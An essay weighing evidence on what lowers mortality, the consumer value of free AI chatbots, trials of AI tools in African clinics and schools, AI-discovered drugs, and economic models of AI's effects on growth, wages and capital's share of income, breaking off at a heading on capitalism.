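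According to *The Determinants of Mortality* (Cutler, Deaton and Lleras-Muney, 2006), China's income per person in 2000 was about the same as that of the United States in the 1880s, but its life expectancy was about 72 years, similar to that of the United States in 1970. Preston attributed only about 15% of the rise in life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s to income alone. In later work on developing countries, he attributed about half to income, literacy and food together.

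### What lowered death rates

Cutler and colleagues divide the fall in mortality into three periods. In the first, from about 1750 to 1850, better food and rising incomes may have caused much of the decline, but historians disagree. One reason for doubt is that English aristocrats of earlier centuries lived no longer than everyone else, though they presumably ate better.

The link between income and health can be weak, as it was in England for much of the nineteenth century. By Crafts's figures, real earnings in Britain rose by 39% between 1820 and 1860. But life expectancy in England stayed at about 41 from 1820 to 1870, mostly because disease spread easily in the crowded new cities. It then climbed to 50 by the first decade of the twentieth century. Nearly all of this gain came after cities had begun to clean up, though Gramm and Solon credit industry and markets with almost the same rise,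 from 41 to 50.

In the second period, from the late nineteenth century, public health did the most to reduce mortality. Cities filtered and chlorinated their water, built sewers and taught people about germs. Cutler and colleagues cite an estimate that clean water alone accounts for half of the fall in American mortality in the first third of the twentieth century.

From the 1930s, medicine became the main source of gains in life expectancy, first through antibiotics and later through treatments for heart disease. American life expectancy rose by seven years between 1960 and 2000, and falling deaths from heart and circulatory disease account for 4.9 of those years, or 70%. Cutler credits medical advances with as much as two-thirds of the fall in those deaths, or up to about 3.3 years of life. Much of the rest of the fall came from people smoking less.

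"Wealthier is Healthier", a 1996 paper by the economists Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers, compares countries and argues that income matters more for health than anything else. Cutler and colleagues reply that between 1960 and 2000 there was almost no relationship between how fast a country's economy grew and how much its life expectancy improved. Almost all of China's post-war fall in infant mortality came before its growth took off after 1980.

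Acemoglu and Johnson have argued that when fewer children die, the population grows and income per person falls for a while. This could hide a real benefit of growth, because the countries where health improves fastest would look poorer than they otherwise would. Even if it does, growth isn't enough by itself, because someone still has to build public works such as sewers.

### Who paid for the knowledge

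Defenders of capitalism can also reply that rich market economies produced the knowledge that moved the curve. A country as poor as China in 1960 could use antibiotics because richer countries had already developed them. Cutler, Deaton and Lleras-Muney (2006) partly agree. In the abstract of the working-paper version of *The Determinants of Mortality*, they call scientific and technical progress the ultimate determinant of health and say that income induced some of it. Richer people will pay more for longer lives, which gives companies a reason to look for new treatments.

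Penicillin is a good test of this reply. Alexander Fleming discovered it at a London hospital in 1928. Scientists at Oxford University turned it into a drug with money from the British government and the Rockefeller Foundation, whose wealth came from Standard Oil. American companies then learned to mass-produce it during the Second World War with their government's help. Capitalism contributed the factories and, through a charity, some of the research money, but no company had set out to find penicillin.

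Profit also directs research towards patients who can pay. Cutler and colleagues point out that companies have much less reason to study malaria or tuberculosis, which mostly kill poor people. A drink of water, salts and sugar that stops children dying of diarrhoea is one of the most valuable treatments for the poor, but it is too cheap to earn anyone much. The World Health Organization, not a company, led the campaign that eradicated smallpox. The Soviet Union proposed that campaign and donated much of the vaccine.

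Schooling is another possible explanation for better health besides income, and *Education and Health* redraws the Preston curve to test it. Cutler and colleagues report that people in the first American states to make schooling compulsory later lived longer. This is better evidence than a simple correlation because laws rather than family choices determined who stayed in school. Income probably does improve health, but most reliably when governments or charities spend some of it on water, schools and medicine.

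### What free AI is worth to its users

GDP counts what people pay, so it largely misses services they use for free. If someone stops paying an accountant $100 for advice and gets equally good advice from a free chatbot, GDP may fall by $100. Economists try to measure this benefit as consumer surplus, the difference between what something is worth to its users and what they pay for it.

To estimate it for AI, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in exchange for a sum of money. Each person saw one sum, chosen at random from seven between $1 and $500. The share who refused at each price traces out a demand curve, and the area under it is the average value per user. In March 2026 the average was $124.50 a month, so the yearly total was

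$124.50 × 115.3 million users × 12 = $172 billion.

An earlier and better-known estimate is smaller. Collis and Brynjolfsson's Wall Street Journal article, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), put the surplus for 2024 at $97 billion, compared with about $7 billion in American revenue for the main AI companies. The $97 billion comes from multiplying 82.3 million users by $98 a month. It may be too high, because $98 is also the average from the July 2025 survey, and the median user in a smaller December 2024 survey would have given up AI for 52 cents.

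Nguyen's web page *What is generative AI worth?* tracks the estimate over time. The newest figure, from July 2026, was $183 billion a year, or a little under 0.6% of American GDP. The value per user had fallen slightly since March, so the increase in the total came from new users.

A small group accounts for most of these totals. In March 2026 the median user would have given up AI for about $11 a month, less than a tenth of the $124.50 average. If every user valued it at the median, the total would be about $16 billion instead of $172 billion. About 12% of people turned down even $500. The calculation uses $500 for them, which contributes about $60 of the average. Some of them may be programmers who would lose work without AI. Others may have disliked the question, since no one was going to pay them.

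The comparison with revenue also makes AI companies look more generous than they are. Investors are paying for much of the computing behind free chatbots, so part of the surplus comes from shareholders and may not last. The estimate leaves out people who don't use AI but are worse off because of it, such as an illustrator whose clients have switched to generated pictures.

People sometimes value things that don't make them happier, so surveys of what they would miss don't necessarily show what improves their lives. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks. The typical user wanted about $100 to do it, but those who left reported feeling slightly better afterwards. AI may be different, since most people in the 2026 survey used it to find information and get practical guidance, but experiments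 that measure health or learning directly are better evidence.

### AI in Kenyan and Nigerian clinics

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in mostly rich countries. In Kenya, clinical officers with three-year diplomas provide much of the basic care. Penda Health, a chain of private clinics in and around Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult to check their work. As an officer types notes, OpenAI's GPT-4o reads them and shows a green, yellow or red light. The officer has to look at a red warning but can ignore its advice.

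*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. Doctors who reviewed samples of the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors where officers had it. But the difference in how patients later felt was small enough to be chance. In the group with the tool, 3.8% of patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The researchers worked for OpenAI, Penda and the county government.

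*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, stricter trial, which randomly assigned 103 of Penda's clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main measure was treatment failure within two weeks, which included patients coming back still ill, going to hospital or dying. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinical officers had the tool and 2.0% of the other patients.

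The two groups' patients were spread unevenly across the 16 clinics. After adjusting for this, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that AI prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, although the unadjusted percentages were slightly worse for AI. The plausible range ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 to one more, so AI may have had no effect. They had designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, which now looks unlikely.

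The officers didn't always use good advice. A panel of doctors reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% mostly or entirely appropriate, but officers ignored 23% completely. Michigan Public (2026) describes a case where the tool helped. A Kenyan clinician named Njeri said that without the tool, she would have sent a child home. Instead, she referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis and began treatment. Such cases may be too rare among thousands of patients with coughs and fevers to change the average outcome.

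Better notes also don't reliably indicate better care. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues tested a similar tool in two clinics in Kano, Nigeria (*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, 2026). Health workers wrote a plan for each patient, then revised it after seeing AI feedback. A doctor examined the same patient separately, provided the actual treatment, and later judged both plans without knowing which was which.

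The health workers liked the AI's feedback and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. University doctors who read the notes preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had met the patients saw little or no improvement. The effect on laboratory testing was also mixed, since the AI led workers to drop some needless malaria tests but order others for anaemia and urinary infections. The AI made almost four recommendations per patient. Workers followed about a third of them, and were barely better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the doctor's.

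The Nigerian findings make Korom's result less convincing, because that result relied on doctors reading notes. Both Kenyan studies used a model that newer ones have far surpassed. The newer models may give better advice, but they can't make a health worker follow it or restock an empty pharmacy. On the evidence so far, AI in these clinics is cheap and seems safe, but nobody has shown that it makes patients healthier.

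### A tutor and a business adviser

The results in education are more encouraging. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2024 World Bank trial in nine public secondary schools in Benin City, Nigeria. First-year students volunteered, and a lottery decided which of them were offered twelve 90-minute after-school sessions. In these sessions, pairs of students practised English with Microsoft's Copilot while a teacher supervised.

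Six weeks later, the students offered a place scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English than those who had lost the draw, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile. They also did better in the regular end-of-year English exam, which covered much more than the sessions had. De Simone and colleagues equate the gains with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling, though this comparison reflects how little students normally learn as much as it reflects the effect of AI.

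The trial also doesn't separate the chatbot's effect from that of the extra hours of supervised English, which came to 18 for students who attended every session. A teacher with a good textbook might have achieved some of the same gain. Students benefited on average, but those already doing well or from better-off families benefited more. Girls gained more than boys, which helped them catch up. Another trial, in Ghana, found an even larger effect, 0.36 standard deviations, among students who used a mathematics tutor on a phone for an hour a week.

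AI advice helped some Kenyan business owners and apparently hurt others. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave a random selection of 640 small-business owners access to an assistant built on GPT-4. They found no clear effect on average. Owners whose businesses had been doing well improved their results by just over 15%, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse.

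The two groups had asked similar questions and received similar advice, but according to Otis and colleagues, they differed in which advice they chose and how they carried it out. Among customer-support agents, by contrast, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that beginners gained the most from AI. A support agent needs an answer to one customer's question, and the assistant had learned from the best agents. A struggling shopkeeper may get five reasonable suggestions, such as cutting prices or advertising more, and must judge which one suits the shop. The Nigerian health workers had the same difficulty. AI may therefore help least where people most lack the experience to judge its advice.

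### Medicines found with AI

Medicines developed with AI could help people who never use a chatbot. The most advanced example is rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills within a few years. The company Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein the drug targets and to design the molecule.

*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu et al., 2025) reports a trial of an AI-discovered lung drug in 71 patients in China. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more air on average, while those on a placebo had lost about 20. The result is promising, but each of those groups had fewer than 20 people.

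On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave the first patient a dose in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before a company asks for approval. Insilico calls it the first such trial of a drug from generative AI (*Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3*, 2026). The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well.

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 80 to 90% of AI-discovered molecules passed Phase 1, which mainly tests safety. This is higher than the usual industry rate. Only about 40% passed Phase 2, which tests whether a drug works, and that is similar to the rate for other drugs. The samples were small, but the results suggest that AI has been better at designing safe molecules than at identifying what causes a disease.

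### Who pays and who gets access

Private companies built the AI in all of these projects, but they did not pay for most of the tests on poor patients and students.

| Project | Who paid | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial in Kenyan clinics | Gates Foundation, with computing credits from OpenAI | No significant change in treatment failures |
| Trial in Nigerian clinics | Gates Foundation and World Bank | Little or no improvement, according to doctors who saw the patients |
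| Tutoring in Nigeria | Mastercard Foundation, in a World Bank project | Better English scores |
| Rentosertib | Mostly Insilico's investors | Final trial under way |

The World Bank belongs to governments, but the Gates and Mastercard foundations got their money from successful companies, so defenders of capitalism can claim some credit for the foundations' work. Still, donors chose to spend that money on Kenyan and Nigerian clinics and schools, where a company would have found few customers able to pay.

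Competition has made AI cheap. In the Kenyan trial, GPT-4o cost 4 cents per patient, and officers using it spent about 15 cents less per patient on antibiotics. At those prices, the cost of the model no longer keeps poor countries from using AI. But De Simone and colleagues could work only in schools with computer labs, and even there the power and the internet often failed. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, estimated that 2.2 billion people were still offline in 2025.

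The people in these trials were therefore better placed than most to benefit from AI. Penda's clinics are private and urban, and they already had electronic records, while many rural clinics still keep theirs on paper. Poor countries may have the most to gain from AI because they have so few doctors and teachers, but they also have the least of the infrastructure it needs. Markets made the software cheap, but bringing electricity to a village school has usually taken public money as well.

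### Harms to count against the gains

Students can learn less with AI if it does their work for them. De Simone and colleagues cite an experiment in Türkiye by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, in which high-school students practised mathematics with GPT-4. Those with an ordinary chatbot solved more practice problems, but on a later exam without it they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. The Nigerian trial used prompts designed to make Copilot behave like a tutor, so its results may not apply to teenagers using a chatbot on their own to finish homework.

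Skilled workers may be at risk too. The gastroenterologist Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied Polish clinics where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one growth 28% of the time before the clinics introduced it and 22% of the time afterwards. Other changes at the clinics might explain the drop. Agweyu and colleagues raise the same worry about clinical officers, who would have less training to fall back on if the tool stopped working.

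AI's energy use raises electricity bills and worsens air pollution for some people who don't use AI. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates that data centres, including those used for work other than AI, consumed about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and projects that their consumption will more than double by 2030. Where the extra power comes from coal or gas, people nearby breathe dirtier air. In the PJM electricity market, which covers all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern American states, the independent market monitor calculated that demand from data centres added $9.3 billion to the cost of securing enough generating capacity for 2025–26. Utilities pass much of that cost on to households, and estimates of AI's consumer surplus don't subtract it.

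## Forecasts of abundance and of displaced labour

Forecasts of AI's effect on the economy range from a productivity gain of less than 1% over ten years to growth of 18% a year with collapsing wages. The most optimistic describe abundance, in which AI makes most goods and services far cheaper and more plentiful. Economists using similar theory reach different numbers because they disagree about how much work AI will take over and how much the economy will depend on the work that remains.

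### Acemoglu's estimate

Daron Acemoglu made the best-known low forecast in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He relied on Hulten's theorem, a rule for working out what a cheaper way of doing some tasks adds to total factor productivity:

rise in total factor productivity ≈ those tasks' share of the economy × the saving in their cost.

If haulage makes up 5% of the economy and better lorries cut its cost by 10%, the whole economy can produce about 0.5% more from the same resources.

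Acemoglu started from an estimate that AI could affect 19.9% of the economy's tasks. Other research suggested that using it would be worth the cost within ten years for only about 23% of those, which leaves 4.6%. Early experiments with customer support agents and office writers pointed to a labour saving of about 27%. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of such tasks, so their total cost would fall by about 14.4%, and

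4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%.

That is the total gain over a decade. Acemoglu thought even this might be too high because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI, so he lowered the estimate to about 0.53%.

AI's progress has since put all of these inputs in doubt. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports experiments with AI on consulting, data analysis and management tasks, in which each year of progress in the leading models cut the time a task took by a further 8%. Projecting this forward, the paper replaces Acemoglu's 27% with 175.1% and calculates a gain of 19.9% × 175.1% × 57%, or about 20% over ten years. (The 57% is labour's share of the cost.)

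The new figure, 30 times Acemoglu's, is too high. It leaves out the 23%, which amounts to assuming that firms will use AI for every task AI can affect. It also treats extra output per hour as a cost saving. Someone who produces 175% more per hour needs 64% less time for the same work, and Acemoglu's formula should use the 64%. The table corrects this and then changes his other inputs one at a time. The half in the last row is invented.

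| Assumption | Rise in total factor productivity over ten years |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 0.66% |
| AI saves 64% of labour time instead of 27% | 1.6% |
| Firms also use AI for every task it can affect | 6.8% |
| AI can also affect half of all tasks | 17% |

A gain of 6.8% over ten years is about 0.66% a year, so the economy would gain each year what Acemoglu expected in a decade. Dropping the 23% raises the estimate most, and that figure is also the most outdated input. It came from a study of image-recognition systems, which firms often had to pay someone to build, whereas a general-purpose model now costs very little to use. But firms can be slow to adopt even cheap technology, and most still use AI lightly.

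*Contra Acemoglu on AI* raises an objection to Acemoglu's estimate that better inputs would not answer. It says he set aside AI's effect on research, possibly its most important effect, in a single sentence. It argues that if more fields could make discoveries with heavy computing, that alone could double the growth rate of productivity.

### Why unlimited output of one thing is not enough

Hulten's theorem works for small changes. It is a poor guide to what happens when AI makes some tasks almost free, because tasks depend on one another. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones explored this problem in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). A simple version has two equally important kinds of work, such as office work (x) and hands-on work (y):

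output = 1 / (0.5/x + 0.5/y).

With one unit of each, output is 1. If AI raises office work to 10 units, output rises only to 1.82. As office work grows without limit, 0.5/x approaches zero and output approaches 2. It can't go higher because builders have time to build only so many homes, however many drawings architects produce.

This formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of one half, so neither kind of work can easily replace the other. With an elasticity of 2, buyers would switch between them much more readily, and a hundredfold increase in office work would raise output thirtyfold instead of almost doubling it. The threshold is an elasticity of 1, below which the kind of work that stays scarce limits total output.

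Workers benefit when their work is scarce and limits output. As office work becomes unlimited in the example, output doubles but the pay of hands-on workers quadruples, because nearly all income now goes to them. Their higher pay makes services such as nursing and haircuts more expensive for customers, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease.

With many tasks instead of two, and the same elasticity, output rises to 1/(1 − s) times its old level if AI makes a share s of the tasks unlimited, even if nobody changes jobs. Automating half the tasks doubles output, automating 90% multiplies it by 10, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. The last few tasks therefore add far more output than the first half. Two people who agree on everything AI does today can still forecast very different growth if only one of them expects automation to stop at 90%.

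### How growth could accelerate

Research also has bottlenecks. A laboratory with unlimited ideas for drugs still has to wait to see whether patients get better. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews work showing how steps that are hard to improve can limit AI's effect on discovery. It also describes a newer model in which growth can explode despite such bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

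Acemoglu's co-author Pascual Restrepo shows how automated research would change growth. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, starts from the idea that discoveries get harder to make as knowledge advances:

growth rate of technology = research effort / (level of technology)^β.

A larger β means that new ideas become harder to find more quickly. As long as people do the research, effort can't grow for long without more researchers, so population limits technology. If computers can do every part of it, effort grows with computing power instead, and in the long run

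growth of output = growth of computing power × (1 + 1/β).

If computing power grows by 20% a year and β is 2, output grows by 30% a year and doubles in less than three years. Twenty percentage points of that growth come from having more computers at work, and the other ten come from the discoveries they make.

In Restrepo's model growth is fast but steady. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh of the University of Virginia find that it could instead keep accelerating, which they call a growth singularity (*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, 2024). The difference is that Restrepo fixes the growth rate of computing power in advance. If a richer economy builds more computers, and those computers make discoveries that enrich it further, growth keeps speeding up. Restrepo accepts that an explosion in computing power would produce an explosion in growth, but doesn't assume one. Power stations and chip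 factories take years to build, which makes steady growth more plausible at first, although it doesn't rule out acceleration later.

### Output and pay can part ways

None of this determines what happens to wages. Suppose machines do one kind of work and people do another, with half of all income going to each at first. The number of machines then rises tenfold while the number of people stays the same. The table shows the results for different elasticities of substitution. Output and pay both start at 100.

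| How easily machines replace people | Output | Pay per worker | Machines' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of 0.5 | 182 | 331 | 9% |
| Elasticity of 2 | 433 | 208 | 76% |
| Perfect substitutes | 550 | 100 | 91% |

Workers gain most in the case with the least output growth, because the economy there can't do without them. In the middle row, workers' pay doubles even though their share of income falls from 50% to 24%, so a falling labour share doesn't necessarily mean lower pay.

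Pay doesn't fall in any row, because the machines never take over a task that people were doing. When machines do take over such tasks, pay depends on what Korinek and Suh describe as a race between automating tasks and adding machines. Automating a task pushes workers into the tasks that are left, which lowers pay, while adding machines makes the remaining human work scarcer by comparison, which raises pay.

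Wages in the model depend on how many machines have been built as well as on what machines can do. If machines are able to do 80% of tasks, the economy needs 4 units of capital per worker before they can take over all of those tasks. With only 3 units, people still have to do some of the work that machines could do, and competition pushes every wage down to what a machine earns. Korinek and Suh's model economy starts with 4.6 units per worker. Without further investment, its wages would fall to that level, a little over a third of the starting wage, once machines could do about 82% of tasks.

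The long-run outcome depends on how quickly machines take over the remaining human tasks compared with how quickly capital can grow. In Korinek and Suh's example, capital can grow by up to 18% a year, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half.

| Share of remaining tasks automated each year | Long-run wage growth a year | Long-run output growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2% |
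| 9% | 18% | 18% |
| 15% | 6% | 18% |
| 18% | 0% | 18% |
| More than 18% | 0%, after wages collapse to the floor | 18% |

When the rate of automation is 9% or less, faster automation is good for workers, and wages grow at twice that rate. Above 9%, investment can't keep up, and faster automation slows wage growth, eventually to zero. The exact thresholds mean little because they depend on invented values, including machines that produce half their own worth every year. But the general condition is useful. Wages rise if investment stays ahead of automation, stall if the two are level, and fall if automation gets ahead. If machines eventually become able to do everything, wages collapse however much people save.

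In Korinek and Suh's simulations, if machines can do all work within 20 years, wages rise slightly at first and then collapse before the last task is automated. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In another simulation, AI quickly takes over many tasks but leaves some that are very hard to automate. Wages collapse there too, but start to recover around the ninth year, when there are enough machines to make workers scarce again. That path resembles Allen's explanation of Engels' pause, in which British wages stagnated until there was enough capital to go with the new technology.

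A shortage of capital should raise interest rates. Philip Jefferson of the Federal Reserve has said that permanently faster productivity growth could raise them because firms would want to borrow more (Rugaber). Higher rates would fit either a healthy boom or the early part of a race that workers are losing, so telling the two apart would also require watching wages.

The outlook for wages is worse when Korinek and Suh add a resource whose supply cannot grow, such as land or minerals. Additional machines then compete with people for that resource, so wages can keep falling as the economy adds machines, and growth eventually stops. But if people insist on having humans in certain jobs, such as judge or priest, and enough such jobs exist, wages can keep growing even when machines could do all the work.

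### Is there a floor under wages?

Restrepo is more reassuring about a world in which computers can do every job. He distinguishes work that growth depends on, such as producing energy, from work that people value but growth doesn't require, such as crafts and hospitality. In his account, computers eventually do all the essential work, but people may keep some of the rest because computing power is limited and more valuable elsewhere.

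Workers still earn something because they save computing power. Suppose replacing a cook for an hour would use computing power that could otherwise produce $25 worth of goods. Nobody will pay the cook more than $25 an hour, but competition for cooks can keep the wage close to that amount. If the economy grows tenfold, the cook still earns about $25 an hour. Almost all the growth goes to the owners of computers, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

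Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs at least 10^16 operations a second and that all the world's computers together could perform about 10^21. On these figures, eight billion brains have about 80,000 times the capacity of all those computers. Even if computing power doubled every year, it would take about 16 years to catch up. The estimates are very rough, and the figure for computers is from 2023.

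Restrepo also argues that workers as a group can't end up poorer than before. If they did, some of them could set up a zone without AI, work there as they used to, and earn their old wages. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers lose nearly two-thirds of their pay, which seems to contradict him. The two models make different assumptions about what workers would need to take into such a zone.

In Korinek and Suh's starting economy, one worker and 4.6 units of capital produce about 2.14 units of output a year, of which the worker gets 1.40 and the owner of the capital gets 0.73. After the collapse, a worker and a unit of capital each earn 0.50, so the owner's income rises to 2.30. The worker and owner together earn more than before, so their combined income would fall if they set up a zone without AI. A worker who went alone would have no tools, and renting them would now cost about three times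 as much.

Restrepo's argument avoids this problem by assuming that only skill and computing power are scarce. He concedes that the argument fails when workers also need another scarce resource, but he expects AI to increase the supply of energy and even usable land. That is possible in the long run, but nearly all workers today use buildings and equipment that someone else owns, so Korinek and Suh's case looks closer to the world in which AI would arrive.

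How workers fare during the transition also depends on what limits automation. If the constraint is computing power, firms automate gradually and workers have time to move to other work. If the constraint is knowing how to automate a job, there may already be plenty of computing power when firms learn how. Restrepo finds that wages then drop suddenly for people whose last remaining task has been automated, while people doing work that machines can't yet do may earn a large premium for a time.

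### Capital in the 22nd century

If most income goes to capital, who owns that capital matters more than wages do. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, revisits Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty's argument did not hold in the past but probably will in the future.

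Piketty's account of the past holds only if capital replaced labour easily, and most evidence suggests that it did not. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the American economy. Extra capital then adds little without more workers, just as a third hammer adds little for a carpenter with two hands. As the rich saved more, the return on each unit of capital therefore fell and wages rose. This limited capital's share of income, which has stayed between about 20% and 40% in rich countries.

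Robots that need no human workers would end this correction. Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has it all. For American income before redistribution, it is 0.42. They think it could settle around 0.95 under full automation, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

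In practice the gap would keep widening. If two families start with equal fortunes and reinvest everything, but one earns 8% a year through private funds and the other earns 5%, the first will be four times as rich as the second after 50 years. Access to such funds already matters more than it used to, since private firms' share of American corporate capital has grown from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Many less wealthy people hold their savings in their homes, which would be of little use to an economy of robots.

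Trammell and Patel also expect poor countries to stop catching up with rich ones. The main advantage of poor countries has been plentiful labour, which becomes much more productive when they import machines and methods. Once production no longer needs that labour, countries with little capital will have little to offer unless they own useful land or minerals.

The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, agrees that AI could raise capital's share of income but thinks that a share of 100% needs extreme assumptions. Either machines must replace people perfectly in everything, or capital must always earn enough to justify more saving, however much capital there already is. He thinks that capital's share might reach 60 or 70% and then level off.

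His best argument is that the progress that lets machines replace people also makes machines obsolete faster. An investor who wants a 5% return on a $20,000 server that loses 10% of its value each year needs it to earn $3,000 a year. If rapid progress in AI makes the server lose 40% a year instead, it has to earn $9,000. Machines therefore become more expensive to own, and investment should run out of profitable uses sooner.

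Albrecht is probably right that labour's share won't reach zero in any period worth planning for. But he is wrong that perfect substitutes would make labour worthless, since in Restrepo's model even a fully replaceable worker saves the cost of the computer that would replace them. In Albrecht's own middle case, capital's share would rise from 40% to 70%, halving labour's share. Pay could still rise if the economy more than doubled, but the gap between owners and everyone else would grow enormously. Trammell and Patel's warning about inequality therefore doesn't depend on the economy reaching their endpoint.

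### What forecasters expect

Most forecasters expect far less upheaval than these models allow. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey conducted between October 2025 and February 2026 of 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and policy organisations, 401 members of the public, and 38 "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in forecasting contests).

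Economists forecast how capable AI would be by 2030 and what would happen to the American economy by 2030 and 2050. They gave a 47% chance to moderate progress, in which AI can run research laboratories with some supervision and do coding tasks that take a person five days. They gave a 14% chance to rapid progress, in which AI can run a company as well as a competent chief executive and robots can do nearly all household and factory work faster than people.

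*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a median forecast of 2.5% annual growth in every group, slightly above the 2.0% that government agencies and private forecasters typically expect over the medium run. When the researchers told economists to assume rapid progress, the median rose only to 3.5%. For 2050, economists typically saw an 80% chance that growth would fall between 1.0% and 7.0%, far below Korinek and Suh's 18%.

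The forecasts for work and wealth changed more. About 62.6% of American adults were working or looking for work in 2025. Assuming rapid progress, economists expected this share to fall to 59.1% in 2030 and 55% in 2050, with AI responsible for about half of the drop, or some 10 million jobs. The range for 2050 was wide, from 45.5% to 61%. Participation is a poor guide to pay, because people may leave work when wages fall or when they can afford to stop. Under the same assumption, economists expected the richest tenth to own 80% of national wealth by 2050, a share last seen in 1939.

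These economists and the believers in abundance disagree mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about whether it is coming. Raising the economists' 14% chance of rapid technological progress to 40% would increase their expected growth only from 2.5% to about 2.8%, on the rough assumption that their median forecasts can be treated as averages.

Economists expected so little partly because firms took decades to make good use of electricity, people would remain a bottleneck in some industries, and power stations and data centres take years to build. They also mentioned ageing populations and wars. Those who forecast the fastest growth mostly expected AI to bring scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh these obstacles.

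Such reasons justify doubts about 18% growth by 2030. They are less convincing for 2050 if robots have by then been able to do nearly all factory work for 20 years, since robots could build the power stations. A median forecast of 3.5% seems plausible only if large bottlenecks remain even then. Perhaps they will, because of regulation or a preference for human company, but the wide 80% range is a better guide to what economists know than the median.

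### Whose record deserves weight

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| When AI would solve a major open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
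| Score on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (typical forecast) | 5.7% |

Todd includes his own mistakes. Although he was more bullish than most, he gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a problem like the one in the first row by December 2027. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI development that many readers dismissed as alarmist, was unusually accurate. Progress has been 70 to 90% as fast as it described. It underestimated revenue, projecting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

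This is good evidence that economists' forecasts of AI's abilities are too low. But Todd chose which forecasts to compare, and the 18 months were a time of unusually fast progress. Anyone who habitually expects fast progress will look accurate after such a period, but might look rash after a slower one.

The record is much less useful for judging wage forecasts. A forecast of wages in a world with very capable AI depends on how capable AI becomes and how the economy responds. Todd's comparison tests predictions of capability. On the economic response, he notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on output or employment by now. But that doesn't show whether an explosion will eventually come, because people who expect one and people who think it will never come made similar predictions for 2026.

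AI companies' revenue does not indicate how the technology will affect wages. A firm might pay Anthropic $1 million for a tool that makes its staff more valuable, or the same amount for one that replaces them.

Forecasts about particular jobs have a worse history. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small collection of famous predictions, had graded five by August. Only one had come true, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The failures include Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Five predictions are far too few to rank anyone, but Hinton's radiology forecast shows that someone can be right about what AI is learning to do and wrong about a job. Two of Korinek and Suh's simulations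 take their timetables from Hinton's later guess that AI might match people within 5 to 20 years.

A sensible reader would therefore rely on forecasters with good recent records to predict when AI will gain new abilities, and would expect those abilities sooner than most economists do. Nobody has a record that is much use for predicting wages, because no economy has ever had machines that could do nearly everything. The models are still useful for identifying what to watch: whether investment keeps pace with automation, and whether essential work remains that only people can do.

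### What the outcomes would mean for capitalism

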